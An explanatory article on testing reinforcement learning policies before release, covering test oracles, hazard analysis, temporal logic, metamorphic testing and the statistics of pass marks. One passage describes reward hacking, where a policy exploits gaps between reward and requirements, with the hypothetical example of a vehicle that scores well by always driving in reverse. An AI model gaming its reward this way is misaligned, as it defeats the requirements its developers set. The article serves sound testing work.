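# Testing reinforcement learning policies before deployment and deciding when to retrain them

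## What a policy is and where testing comes between training and deployment

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. It tries actions, receives a numerical reward for what follows, and gradually favours the actions that earned more. Training produces a policy, a rule that picks an action based on what the program observes. The policy is now usually a neural network. Engineers use policies to control robots, vehicles and game characters, and AI companies apply the same family of methods to language models. Developers don't write the rule by hand and can't check it by reading the network's weights, so they test the policy before releasing it. If it fails, they may train it further, and then they need to test it again.

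### A running robot as a Markov decision process

Spot is a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics. In *High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot*, Miller, Yu and colleagues (2025) used simulation to train a policy that makes Spot run. Fifty times a second, the policy receives 48 numbers: the velocity and rotation of the body, the direction of gravity, the velocity an operator has asked for, the angle and speed of each of the twelve joints, and the policy's own previous output. It returns twelve numbers, one per joint. Each sets how far the joint's target angle is from its resting position (an output of 1 means 0.2 radians), and a spring-and-damper formula turns the gap between the target and actual angles into motor torque.

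The usual mathematical description of such a problem is the Markov decision process, which has four parts, (S, A, P, R):

- S is the set of states. For Spot a state covers everything physical that matters, including the grip of the ground and the weight on the robot's back.
- A is the set of actions, here the twelve joint targets.
- P gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. In training the simulator's physics supplies P. After release the world does.
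- R assigns a reward to each step.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy, written π, maps states to actions or to probabilities over actions. In practice, a policy often receives only part of the state. Spot's policy, for instance, gets no reading of how slippery the ground is. *Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026), a tool for testing policies, adds an observation function to the definition to account for this.

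One run from a starting situation to an end is an episode. Spot's episodes end after 20 seconds (a thousand decisions), or when the body or a leg above the foot touches the ground, or when the robot reaches the edge of the simulated terrain. The reward pays for matching the requested velocity and subtracts for such things as slipping feet and high torque. Adding up the rewards of one episode gives the return:

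G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … 

The discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away keeps about 37% of its weight. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

### Why a high return is not a test result

Expected return is an average, so it hides rare disasters. Suppose a full run earns 100 and a fall earns nothing. A policy that falls once in fifty episodes averages 98, which beats a policy that never falls but runs a little slower and earns 97 every time. The problem grows as training succeeds. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) points out that a well-trained agent collects high reward almost everywhere under standard conditions, so reward does little to help a tester find the critical failures that remain.

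The average also covers only the situations that occurred in training. Miller and colleagues varied the static friction of the ground between 0.3 and 1.0 and the mass of the robot's body by up to 2.5 kilograms either way, but they did not vary the friction inside the joints. A high return from those episodes does not show how the policy would perform on ice or with worn knee joints. Some of the episodes are also out of date because earlier versions of the policy produced them. *DreamTest* (2026), a method for finding failures, therefore reruns each recorded configuration with the final agent before counting it.

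A reward function is only an attempt to express the requirements as numbers. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated delivery vehicle that must meet three requirements: reach its goal before its energy runs out in at least 60% of missions, be in unsafe zones for no more than 20 time steps, and hit the obstacle in at most 10% of missions. The reward function adds points for progress towards the goal and subtracts 0.1 for each step in an unsafe zone and 10 for a collision. A hundred steps in unsafe zones therefore carry the same penalty as one collision, though the requirements don't include this equivalence. A policy can also exploit gaps between the reward and the requirements, which is called reward hacking. The paper gives the hypothetical example of a vehicle that scores well but always drives in reverse.

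A test leaves the reward out. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines a test case x as a starting state plus a key that fixes the simulator's random numbers, so that the same test always plays out the same way for the same deterministic policy. The test oracle, the rule that decides pass or fail, is then

O(x, π) = TC(exec(x, π)) ∈ {0, 1},

where exec runs the policy from x and TC checks the resulting trajectory against a criterion such as "no collision". Here 0 is a pass and 1 a failure.

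### Failures and faults, tests and proofs

Software engineers distinguish a failure from the fault, or defect, that causes it. Bernstein, in *Software Verification*, defines a failure as a deviation between a product's actual and intended behaviour. For a policy, that is an episode that breaks a stated requirement. The fault behind it can lie outside the learned network. If Spot falls on a wet floor, the simulator may never have included wet floors, the reward may have favoured speed over footing, or the code that converts outputs to joint angles may contain a bug. One fault can cause thousands of failures, or none during an entire test campaign. Tests find failures, but someone still has to identify the fault to know which earlier stage needs repair.

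Testing samples behaviour: a thousand passed episodes show that the policy passed in those thousand configurations, and statistics can say something about others drawn in the same way. Verification, in the strict sense, proves that a property holds for everything a mathematical model allows. (Usage is loose. The lecture slides *Software Validation and Testing* reserve the word for formal techniques and warn that some people use it for testing, and Bernstein's own course does exactly that.)

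The weakest part of a proof is the model it relies on. Imrie and colleagues modelled their vehicle as a chain of states that recorded only the mission's status, the remaining energy and the distances to the obstacle and the unsafe zones. They estimated the probabilities of moving between these states from 5,000 trial runs and planned the checks for PRISM, a program that calculates properties such as the chance of reaching a goal over all paths through a chain. The check gave a 60.4% chance of reaching the goal. That figure follows from the chain, but the chain is an estimate from samples and leaves out most of what the vehicle's sensors measure. Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026), in *RL-STPA*, add that formal methods scale badly and typically need simplified versions of the policy. This is why the step usually comes with the qualifier "where feasible".

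### The sequence of gates

Imrie and colleagues divide the work into six stages, and *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process (RLQP)* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2025) divides it into seven steps, in much the same order. Each step is a gate with an acceptance criterion, which the team should set before it sees any results.

| Gate | Decision | Where a failure can send the work |
|---|---|---|
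| Requirements | What counts as a failure, and how rare failures must be | The design of the wider system, if no policy could plausibly comply |
| Training | Whether a candidate has learned enough to be worth testing | Reward, observations, network or training settings |
| Simulation tests | Whether failures are rare enough, in ordinary and in deliberately hard configurations | Training conditions, reward, or the simulator |
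| Formal checks, where feasible | Whether a property holds throughout a model | Training, or the model if it is too coarse |
| Hardware or logged-data tests | Whether the simulated results carry over to reality | The simulator and then training, or the requirements |
| Limited release | Whether the policy holds up in use, under restrictions | Tighter restrictions, or any earlier gate |
| Full release | Whether to lift the restrictions | Requirements, since use turns up new ones |

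The vehicle of Imrie and colleagues is an example of a policy tested between training and deployment. Its developers ran 1,000 trials with everything placed at random. The vehicle reached its goal in 60.2% of them, hit the obstacle in 7.56% and spent an average of 15.94 time steps per mission in unsafe zones. The developers passed it, which was generous, because the success rate exceeded the 60% pass mark by only two trials in a thousand. The limit of 20 time steps in unsafe zones also applies to each mission, so an average below 20 does not show that every mission met it.

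A separate verification team, working to a plan the developers had not seen, got similar figures from random trials. In 250 more trials, it started the vehicle 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle. The success rate dropped to 57.6% and the average time in unsafe zones rose to 23.48 steps. Imrie and colleagues count these hard starts against a requirement for missions in general, which is debatable. They advise returning to the stage before training, when the team draws up its training and test plans.

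A failure on hardware can lead developers to revise the simulator or the requirement. In *A Simulation Pipeline to Facilitate Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning Applications*, Silveira, Marshall and Givigi (2025) trained a policy to bring the Spot robot to a chosen position and heading, leaving the leg movements to its built-in controller. In the basic simulator, the policy succeeded every time, to within 0.05 metres and 1 degree. The real robot overshot some goals and oscillated around them because the simulator had left out the time Spot needs to stop. Silveira and colleagues could have corrected the simulator and trained again, but they relaxed the tolerance to 0.3 metres and 17 degrees, and the oscillation went away. Changing the requirement after a failed test was defensible here because the intended patrol task did not need more precision and they reported the change openly.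 Relaxing a tolerance that protected people would be harder to defend.

Miller and colleagues ran a first policy on the real Spot robot and logged the data. They then adjusted eight simulator settings for joint friction and motor limits until simulated runs resembled the logs, and trained a new policy in the adjusted simulator. After one round, the real robot's top speed rose from 3.8 to 5.2 metres per second.

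The order of the checks between training and deployment matters more when a failure would be more serious. Bowers and Thomas (2024) describe a July 2023 test in which learned policies flew a large uncrewed US military aircraft. The policies had been trained in simulation, and the team carried out a hazard analysis before the flight.

*DEPLOY-RL* (2026), a certification method for industrial control, allows three outcomes: deploy the policy, fall back on a conventional controller, or reject the policy. The rationale is that wrongly releasing a policy can cause a safety violation, while withholding one only means accepting the fallback's lower performance. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training language models with reinforcement learning, also uses gates, attaching a fixed action, such as "do not promote", to each failed check.

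### One turn of the loop: a drone in wind

The 2025 qualification slides by Senczyszyn and colleagues follow a policy through testing, retraining and retesting, and the same group's 2026 paper describes most of the set-up. The policy flies a simulated quadrotor, modelled on the small Crazyflie 2.0, that delivers packages in a forest. The policy is a real trained network, and the percentages were measured in simulated runs.

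The requirements included a minimum separation of 0.25 metres from obstacles. After 20 million steps of training, the team tested obstacle avoidance separately, in 20 episodes per condition. The drone started on one side of a tree and had to reach a target on the other. It succeeded in 100% of episodes with one tree and no wind, 90% with a new obstacle type (a cluster of three trees), and 55% with one tree in wind that the slides label heavy. The paper labels that wind medium, at 9 metres per second, and also reports success rates of 95% at 4.5 metres per second and 40% at 18.

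These success rates do not measure how often the drone kept its distance. The slides mark minimum separation as maintained in the baseline condition and violated in the other two. The paper reports violations in the baseline as well, though none led to a loss. The policy therefore failed the 0.25-metre requirement even in the baseline, where its success rate was 100%.

Senczyszyn and colleagues traced the results to too little exposure to wind and similar disturbances during training, and to a reward that did not enforce the separation. They concluded that the policy could either be released only for winds up to 4.5 metres per second and obstacles like those in training, or be retrained with added stages of 3 million steps at each wind level and a new penalty for coming too close.

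According to the slides, adding wind to the training raised the success rate from 55% to 95%. If the retest also used 20 episodes, successes rose from 11 to 19, which is hard to attribute to chance. The evidence is still thin. The 95% comes from a single line in a slide deck, because the later paper omits the retraining results for lack of space. The added training used the same wind levels as the tests, so the figure gives little idea of how the drone would handle gusts it had not trained on. Senczyszyn and colleagues do not report whether the retrained policy still gets past the tree every time in calm air, or whether it now keeps its distance of 0.25 metres.

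## Deciding what counts as a failure

The drone team's rule was to stay at least 0.25 metres from every obstacle. Someone has to choose such rules before testing begins and make them precise enough for a program to apply to thousands of episodes that nobody watches. In some episodes, no policy could have kept the rule, and retraining can't prevent those failures.

### From hazards to requirements

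Senczyszyn and colleagues adapted System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method that Nancy Leveson developed. STPA treats an accident as a failure of control, which can happen while every component works as designed, whereas older methods mostly look for chains of components that break. STPA therefore suits neural networks, because nothing in a network breaks when it picks a bad action.

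The analysis starts from losses, such as an injured person or a wrecked drone, and works back to hazards, meaning states of the system that would lead to a loss in some worst-case environment. The drone's three hazards were getting too close to an obstacle, missing its destination, and failing to recover from an excessive manoeuvre. The team set two constraints. The drone must stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles, and if it comes closer, the system must detect this and act to prevent a collision.

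The analysts then ask which control actions could bring about a hazard. In ordinary STPA they work from a diagram of the control system. A network that goes straight from sensor readings to actions has no such diagram, so Senczyszyn and colleagues divided the mission into phases and studied the policy's behaviour in each. STPA distinguishes four kinds of unsafe control action, shown here for obstacle avoidance:

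| Kind of unsafe action | What the drone does | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | Does not avoid an obstacle ahead | Too close |
| Present when it should not be | Swerves with nothing in the way | Excessive manoeuvre |
| Badly timed | Turns away too late | Too close |
| Wrong strength or duration | Turns away too weakly | Too close |

A loss scenario explains why an unsafe action occurs. In most of the failures in the recorded flights, the drone turned by the wrong amount. It turned too weakly near a cluster of trees, and either too weakly or too hard in wind. The team used such scenarios to derive its requirements, which were either a limit on wind speed or changes to training.

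STPA does not supply the numbers. The 0.25 metres came from the team's initial operating requirements, which also set a speed limit of 15 metres per second and a delivery tolerance of 0.5 metres. Tests built only on these figures would not directly check for a needless swerve, because both constraints concern separation. Rechecking the table row by row is an easy way to find such gaps.

### One requirement as a formula

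Let d(t) be the distance to the nearest obstacle at time t. As a threshold, the separation rule is d ≥ 0.25. To say when the threshold must hold, engineers can use signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for properties of signals that change over time:

φ₁ = G (d ≥ 0.25)

G means "always", which here means throughout the flight. An STL formula also has a robustness value, ρ. A positive value means that the signal satisfies the formula, and the size shows how strongly the signal satisfies or violates it (*Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, 2026). *Stratifying Reinforcement Learning with Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) gives the rules for computing ρ. A condition f ≥ μ has robustness f − μ. "Not" flips the sign, "and" takes the minimum and "or" takes the maximum. "Always" is an "and" over all moments, so it takes the minimum over time,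 and "eventually" takes the maximum.

Here is an invented flight past a tree:

| Time (s) | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d (m) | 1.20 | 0.70 | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| d − 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.06 | −0.07 | 0.02 | 0.35 |

The smallest margin is −0.07, so ρ(φ₁) = −0.07 and the flight fails by seven centimetres. The test oracle only needs the sign.

The second constraint, about what happens after the drone gets too close, needs a time limit before anyone can test it. Suppose the team allows half a second to restore the distance:

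φ₂ = G[0, 2] F[0, 0.5] (d ≥ 0.25)

F means "eventually", so at every moment in the first two seconds the separation must be sufficient at some point in the following half second. Taking the larger of each margin and the next one gives 0.95, 0.45, 0.06, 0.02 and 0.35. The minimum is 0.02, so the same flight passes with a margin of two centimetres. Both formulas are reasonable readings of "keep your distance", so the team should choose between them before seeing any flights.

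The size of ρ also identifies near misses among the passes and gives automated searches a value to minimise. In the tests of *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026), the search stops once it finds a negative value. But the size is easy to misread when a formula joins several requirements. Joining the separation rule to the speed limit means taking the minimum of a margin in metres and a margin in metres per second, so the size of the result, but not its sign, depends on the units unless the team rescales the margins.

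Infrequent sampling can also make the verdict wrong. At its top speed, the drone would travel 7.5 metres between two readings in the table, far enough to pass a tree unnoticed. A real oracle should therefore read the distance at every simulation step.

### Why low reward is a weak oracle

A tester can call an episode a failure when its reward falls below some level, as the testing method AgentFuzz does, according to *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026). This saves writing a separate rule, but the reward may carry very little information. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* points out that all successful episodes earn exactly the same reward in Cart Pole, a standard exercise in which the policy moves a cart to keep a pole balanced on it. An episode in which the pole stood almost still earns the same reward as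 one in which it nearly fell a dozen times. A robustness value based on the pole's angle would distinguish the two.

Discounting causes a different problem because it makes later failures count for less, even when they are just as serious. In *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations*, Eniser, Gros and colleagues (2022) built a driving game called Highway with a 100-point penalty for crashing and a discount factor of 0.95. A crash on the tenth step therefore lowers the return by about 60 points, and a crash on the fortieth lowers it by about 13.

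Explicit rules also need care. Kang and colleagues count a failure in BipedalWalker, a simulated two-legged robot, if the robot falls within 300 steps, so a robot that stands still passes. In CARLA, a detailed driving simulator, they count a failure if the car collides or does not reach its destination within 200 steps, so a late arrival counts the same as a collision. These rules are adequate for their purpose, which was to compare ways of finding failures, but a team deciding on a release would want to count collisions separately.

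### Failures that no policy could avoid

A car can start a test so close to stopped traffic that it will crash whatever the policy does. Eniser and colleagues define a bug so as to leave such cases out. Let P(π, s) be the probability that policy π fails when it starts from state s, and let P*(s) be the lowest failure probability that any policy could achieve from there. State s is a bug in π only if

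P(π, s) > P*(s).

In LunarLander, a game in which the policy fires engines to land a spacecraft, Eniser and colleagues searched for ways to survive from the states where their policy had failed. They found that at least half of the failures were unavoidable.

A failure counts even if no policy could have avoided it. If a drone will meet gusts too strong for any policy to handle, the resulting failures belong in its failure rate. They don't belong on a list of cases for retraining, because the remedy is a more powerful drone or a ban on flying in such weather. A team may therefore need two counts from the same tests, one of broken requirements and one of avoidable failures.

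Test generators also create situations that would never arise in use and in which the task is impossible. In the study by Kang and colleagues, a CARLA configuration has 66 numbers describing the route, the weather, the state of the car and the positions of other vehicles. The task is possible only if these numbers satisfy many unwritten constraints, and Kang and colleagues judged it impractical to check each configuration individually.

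Ruling out configurations in advance can remove good tests. In MountainCar, an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. Kang and colleagues fixed the car's initial speed to avoid starts they considered invalid, such as standing still at the bottom. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* lists nearly the same start, in the middle with no velocity, as the one most likely to expose a failure. If the car can escape from that start, excluding it hides the policy's weakest point.

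Computing P* exactly would show whether a better outcome was possible, but it requires solving the task optimally. *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* (2023) describes recognising a bug as no easier than planning itself. Practical oracles therefore rely on evidence that takes less computation to obtain.

### Checking against a stronger policy

Differential testing runs two systems on the same input and compares the results. For each task, Kang and colleagues trained or obtained a second, more reliable policy, which they call a validation policy. They counted a failure of the tested policy only if the validation policy succeeded in the same configuration.

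| Task | Failure rate of the tested policy | Failure rate of the validation policy |
|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | 1.1% | 0% |
| BipedalWalker | 1.6% | 0% |
| CARLA | 7.2% | 2.5% |

If the validation policy succeeds, that is strong evidence that the configuration can be solved, although in a simulator with random elements it shows this only for the random events of that run. A failure is much weaker evidence that the configuration is impossible, because both policies may have the same weakness, which is quite likely if they trained in the same simulator. The check discards the case whenever the validation policy fails, whichever explanation is correct.

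The CARLA rates put a rough limit on that loss. In 1,000 random configurations, the tested policy would fail about 72 times and the validation policy about 25 times. If all 25 fell among the 72 and were solvable, the check would discard about a third of the genuine failures. The loss could be greater in a search for hard configurations, since the validation policies' low failure rates were measured on random ones. For the same reason, the 0% rate in MountainCar doesn't guarantee that such a search would lose no genuine failures.

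This approach requires a better policy than the one being tested. If the team has one, it should also ask why it isn't releasing that policy instead. There can be good reasons. For example, the better policy may be too slow for the real machine or use information the machine's sensors can't provide. *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (2025) instead compares the tested agent with a planner to separate impossible tasks from defects in the agent's model or training. This removes the need for a second trained policy, but the planner has to be able to solve the task in a simulator, which gets harder as tasks grow.

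### Checking against a harder version of the same test

Metamorphic testing runs a program on several related inputs and checks whether the outputs relate as they should. It comes from software engineering, where it helps testers who can't tell whether a single output is correct. When used to test a policy, it doesn't require a second one. *Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots* (2026) applies the method to robots that act on images and natural-language instructions.

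For policies, Eniser and colleagues compare a hard starting state s with an easier version t. In Highway they make a state easier by removing a car ahead, in LunarLander by lowering the ground, and in BipedalWalker by smoothing the terrain. If the policy fails more often on the easier version, it has a bug there. The proof fits on one line:

P*(t) ≤ P*(s) ≤ P(π, s) < P(π, t)

The first step holds because t is easier, so the best possible policy does at least as well from t. The second holds because no policy beats the best one. The third is the test result. Together they show that π fails from t more often than necessary.

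Estimating these probabilities takes many runs. Eniser and colleagues ran the policy 50 times per state and compared each state with up to 500 harder versions, so checking one state could take about 25,000 episodes. Their faster oracle fixes the simulator's random numbers and runs each version once. It reports a bug if the policy succeeds in the harder version but fails in the easier one. This can produce false reports, because a decision that turns out badly with one set of random events may still be right on average. In LunarLander, though, repeated runs confirmed 98% of the bugs this oracle reported.

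Highway is small enough for Eniser and colleagues to compare their oracles with an exact one. The repeated-run oracle found 553.2 bugs on average, and the exact one found 588.7. With fixed random numbers, the figures were 71.2 and 79.8. These are good results for an oracle based only on the fact that fewer cars make driving easier. The first comparison may slightly overstate the repeated-run oracle's performance, because with 50 noisy runs per state and up to 500 comparisons, a harder version can look easier by chance. Eniser and colleagues left statistical confidence bounds to future work.

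Gross and colleagues used the same method in Gimitest to test a Cart Pole policy. They made states easier by reducing the pole's initial angle from the vertical, and found over 100 cases in which the policy balanced the pole from the harder start but dropped it from the easier one. This is a good argument against testing only the hardest cases. However, reducing the angle doesn't always make the start easier. A pole that leans right but is already swinging left has more room before it falls than an upright pole with the same swing, so reducing its angle would make the start harder and the proof would no longer apply.

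The main weakness of these tests is that they miss consistent failures. A policy that crashes in both versions triggers no report, so a policy that crashed everywhere would have no metamorphic bugs. Gross and colleagues therefore note that these relations are necessary for correctness but not sufficient. Eniser and colleagues recommend small changes between versions, because even a poor policy will probably pass if the easier version is much easier.

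People still have to design the changes for most robot and vehicle simulators, because these don't come with an explicit model of what each action does. *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* derives the changes automatically in classical planning, a field that works with such models.

### Counting avoidable underperformance

A policy can avoid every crash and still do worse than it should. *Using Action-Policy Testing in RL to Reduce the Number of Bugs* (Eniser, Lin and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a bug too, with the aim of using the bug states in further training. Its oracle again compares a hard state s with an easier state t, but by expected total reward. The policy should expect at least as much reward from t as from s. If it expects less, its performance from s shows that it could do better from t.

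Because expected rewards can't be calculated exactly, the oracle runs the policy N times from each state and pairs up the runs. It reports a bug only if the easier state earned less in all N pairs. A larger N reduces false reports but misses more bugs. If the policy did equally well from both states and ties were rare, the chance of a false report would be about (1/2)ᴺ. With N = 5 that is 3%, or roughly 30 false reports in 1,000 pairs of states. With N = 10 it is one in 1,000, but a policy that does worse from the easier state in 90% of pairs would escape a report about 65% of the time.

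This oracle catches bugs that a crash detector cannot, such as a lander that touches down safely after wasting fuel, provided that the reward penalises fuel use. It still misses a policy that does equally badly from both states. It also brings back the weaknesses of reward, which did not distinguish between successful episodes in Cart Pole. A change that makes a task easier to survive may not make it more rewarding. Lowering the ground gives a lander more time, but if the game discounts later rewards, the delay shrinks the landing bonus, and even an ideal policy could receive less reward from the easier state.

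## Setting the pass mark and the number of test episodes

Once the team has a test oracle that separates passes from failures, it must decide what failure rate to accept and how many episodes to run to check that the policy meets it. These decisions depend on each other, because a team that can run only 500 episodes cannot check a pass mark of one failure in a million.

### Four kinds of acceptance criterion

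| Criterion | Example for a delivery drone | When it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute failure rate | Fewer than 0.1% of flights end in a collision | A new use with no existing controller to compare against, or one that puts bystanders at risk |
| No worse than the current controller | Collision rate at most 0.5 percentage points above the present autopilot's | Replacing a system whose risk people already accept |
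| No failure in named critical scenarios | Passes all 40 listed cases, such as a motor failing over a road | Known, serious situations too rare to turn up in random tests |
| Severity-weighted risk | Expected damage per flight below a set sum | Failures that range from trivial to deadly |

An absolute failure rate is hard to judge until the team multiplies it by the amount of use. At 10,000 flights a day, a 0.1% collision rate means ten collisions a day. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), a paper on language models, points out that with a billion users, even a one-in-a-billion failure probability can produce many failures.

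"No worse" needs a margin, because no finite test can show that two failure rates are equal. If both controllers fail in 1% of episodes and the margin is 0.5 percentage points, the team needs about 4,900 episodes with each controller for an 80% chance of showing that the new one is within the margin. Some teams run far fewer, find no significant difference and wrongly call that a pass. In *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) had two robot policies each try 100 times to put a carrot on a plate. One succeeded 68 times and the other 76, and none of their three statistical methods could show a difference between the policies. A team that took this result as "no worse" could easily release the weaker policy.

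*Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* describes a way to build the list of named scenarios. The method takes failures found by any search, keeps those that at least one of several strong policies can pass, and prefers those that most of the policies fail. In a simplified version of the game Space Invaders, about 60% of the failures that a search found for one policy were not passed by any strong policy. Some of those cases are probably impossible, and including even one impossible scenario would block every candidate. There is also a risk that developers will train on the list until the policy passes those scenarios and little else.

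Severity-weighted risk multiplies the probability p of each kind of failure by its severity c and adds the results: R = p₁c₁ + p₂c₂ + … A large drop in scratched parcels can then offset an extra injury, so a team may want a separate limit on injuries.

### What a clean run supports

Suppose a policy fails with probability p, and the team runs n independent episodes drawn as they would occur in use. The chance of seeing no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

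(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A thousand episodes without a failure therefore support a claim that the failure rate is below about 0.3%, and a claim that it is below 0.1% needs 2,995. The drone from the first section got past its tree in 20 of 20 calm episodes, which supports a claim that its failure rate in calm conditions is below 14%.

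The 95% confidence level means that a policy whose failure rate is above the bound has less than a 5% chance of completing every test episode without a failure. The probability that this particular policy's failure rate is below the bound can differ from 95%, because it also depends on how good such policies tend to be.

The rule screens out bad policies but also rejects many acceptable ones. A policy with a true failure rate of 0.05%, half the 0.1% pass mark, has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 episodes without a failure. At a failure rate of 0.01%, the chance is 74%. Developers should therefore aim for a failure rate well below the pass mark, or plan a longer test that allows a few failures.

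The bound limits severity-weighted criteria most, because nearly all the uncertainty can come from a severe failure that never occurred in testing. Suppose a scratched parcel has a weight of 1 unit and an injury has a weight of 10,000. A policy that scratched parcels in 2% of 1,000 flights and injured nobody has an observed risk of 0.02 units per flight. But those flights are too few to rule out an injury rate of 0.3%, which would add 30 units per flight.

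The formula also assumes that episodes are independent and drawn from the conditions expected in deployment. A thousand reruns of one fixed test case with a deterministic policy amount to one test. In a towel-folding experiment, Snyder, Hancock and colleagues used five starting arrangements ten times each, so the 50 trials provide little evidence about a sixth arrangement. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) evaluated its simulated driving policies in 50 episodes per run, and notes that the scenarios came from the pool used in training. Even 50 episodes without a failure would support only a claim that the failure rate is below about 6%, and only for roads like those used in training.

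### When some episodes fail

With k failures in n episodes, the same reasoning gives the exact binomial bound. The upper limit is the value of p at which the chance of seeing k or fewer failures is 5%:

Σ C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ = 0.05, summed over j = 0 to k

C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose which j of the n episodes fail. When k = 0, only one term remains and the formula reduces to the zero-failure bound. For a two-sided interval, the team replaces 5% with 2.5% and finds the lower end in the same way, using the probability of k or more failures. The result is the Clopper–Pearson interval.

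Kang and colleagues measured a 1.6% failure rate for their walking robot, based on 16 failures in 1,000 random configurations. The exact 95% interval runs from 0.9% to 2.6%, and the one-sided upper bound is 2.4%. If the pass mark were 2%, the measured rate would meet it, but the true rate could still be above 2%. Similarly, the delivery vehicle of Imrie and colleagues narrowly cleared its 60% mark, but its true success rate could be below 58%.

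A team can allow a few failures if it sets the maximum before testing. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 0.1%, it needs 2,995 episodes with no failures, 4,742 with at most one, or 6,294 with at most two. A good policy is more likely to pass the longer tests. For example, a policy with a true failure rate of 0.05% passes the three tests 22%, 31% and 39% of the time, respectively.

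### Stopping early without cheating

All these numbers assume that the team chose n beforehand and judges the result once. If the team instead checks after every episode and stops as soon as the results look good, each check is another chance to mistake a lucky streak for a good policy. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues showed this on simulated data by applying Barnard's test, a standard method for comparing two success rates at a fixed sample size, after each trial. The rate of false claims rose above the 5% limit the test was supposed to guarantee.

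Sequential tests set stricter thresholds that remain valid however often the team checks the results. STEP, the method of Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, spreads the allowed error across the trials. With a maximum of 50 trials and a limit of 5%, each trial may add at most 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a false claim. In the towel task, one policy succeeded in 56% of 50 trials and a later checkpoint from the same training run succeeded in 92%. The sequential methods detected the difference after 17 to 23 trials per policy, so more than half of the trials were unnecessary. The experiment used policies that learned from human demonstrations, but the statistics apply equally to reinforcement learning.

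A related method, N-SCORE, is easier to follow by hand. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, start an evidence score X at 1 and update it after each pair of trials:

X ← X · (1 + ξ(r_new − r_old))

Here r is each policy's result, scaled to between 0 and 1, and ξ is a stake between 0 and 1 that the method sets using only earlier trials. If ξ = 0.5 and each trial counts as a success or a failure, the score grows by half when only the new policy succeeds, halves when only the old one succeeds, and doesn't change on a tie. Testing stops and the method declares the new policy better when the score reaches 1/0.05 = 20, which takes eight wins if there are no losses.

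If the new policy is no better on average, the expected multiplier is at most 1. By Ville's inequality, a non-negative score that starts at 1 and is not expected to grow has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20. This limits how often the test reports an improvement when there is none. The paper's theorem is incorrectly worded as a limit on the share of reported improvements that are false.

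Snyder, Badithela and colleagues also compared policies trained with different reinforcement learning algorithms on simulated robots. N-SCORE needed 8 trials per policy to separate one pair and 267 to separate another, out of 1,000 available. In a third case, both policies earned the maximum reward every time, and the test correctly never declared either one better. They report needing up to 70% fewer trials than fixed-size tests when they gave partial credit for unfinished tasks. In one fruit-sorting task, partial credit cut the number of trials per policy from 77 to 18. But a policy can make more progress on average and still drop the bowl more often, so a test of average progress doesn't show which policy fails less.

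Unlike the two methods as described, Wald's older sequential probability ratio test checks a single policy against an absolute pass mark. Suppose the pass mark is a failure rate of 0.1% and the developers hope for 0.02%. The score starts at 1. Each clean episode multiplies it by 0.9998/0.999, or about 1.0008, and each failure multiplies it by 0.0002/0.001 = 0.2. The policy passes when the score reaches 20. A policy that never fails passes after 3,743 episodes, and each failure means it needs about 2,000 more clean ones.

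That is slower than the fixed test, which takes 2,995 episodes if nothing goes wrong. But the sequential test can continue after a failure, which would end the fixed test. A policy with a true failure rate of 0.02% has only a 55% chance of passing the fixed test. With no cap on episodes, it would eventually pass the sequential test, after about 6,300 episodes on average. In practice, the team also sets a maximum number of episodes and counts reaching it as a failure to pass. Starting a fresh test after each failed one, however, brings back the problem of lucky streaks.

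### Why a search does not give a failure rate

A program that searches for failures may find 300 in 1,000 configurations. That 30% failure rate depends on how well the program searches, because it chooses configurations that are likely to make the policy fail. A better search would raise the rate even if the policy stayed the same.

A team can still test hard cases more often and recover the true rate, provided that it knows how much more often. Let u(x) be the probability of configuration x in use and q(x) its probability in the tests. Importance sampling weights each result by the ratio of the two:

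p̂ = (1/N) Σ w(xᵢ) O(xᵢ, π), where w(x) = u(x)/q(x)

As before, O is 1 for a failure. The estimate is right on average because q cancels:

Σ q(x) · [u(x)/q(x)] · O(x, π) = Σ u(x) O(x, π)

The right-hand side is the failure rate in use. The cancellation works only if the tests can produce every configuration that occurs in use and makes the policy fail. The team also has to be able to calculate q. Many searches choose each new configuration by altering earlier ones that came close to failing. This makes the probability of choosing a given configuration hard to calculate, so the failures these searches find can't simply be reweighted afterwards.

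Here is an example. Heavy wind makes up 1% of a drone's use, but the team devotes half of its 1,000 tests to it. The drone fails in 25 of 500 windy episodes and in none of 500 calm ones. The raw rate is 25/1,000 = 2.5%. A windy episode has weight 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 and a calm one 0.99/0.5 = 1.98, so the weighted estimate is

(25 × 0.02 + 0 × 1.98) / 1,000 = 0.0005, or 0.05%

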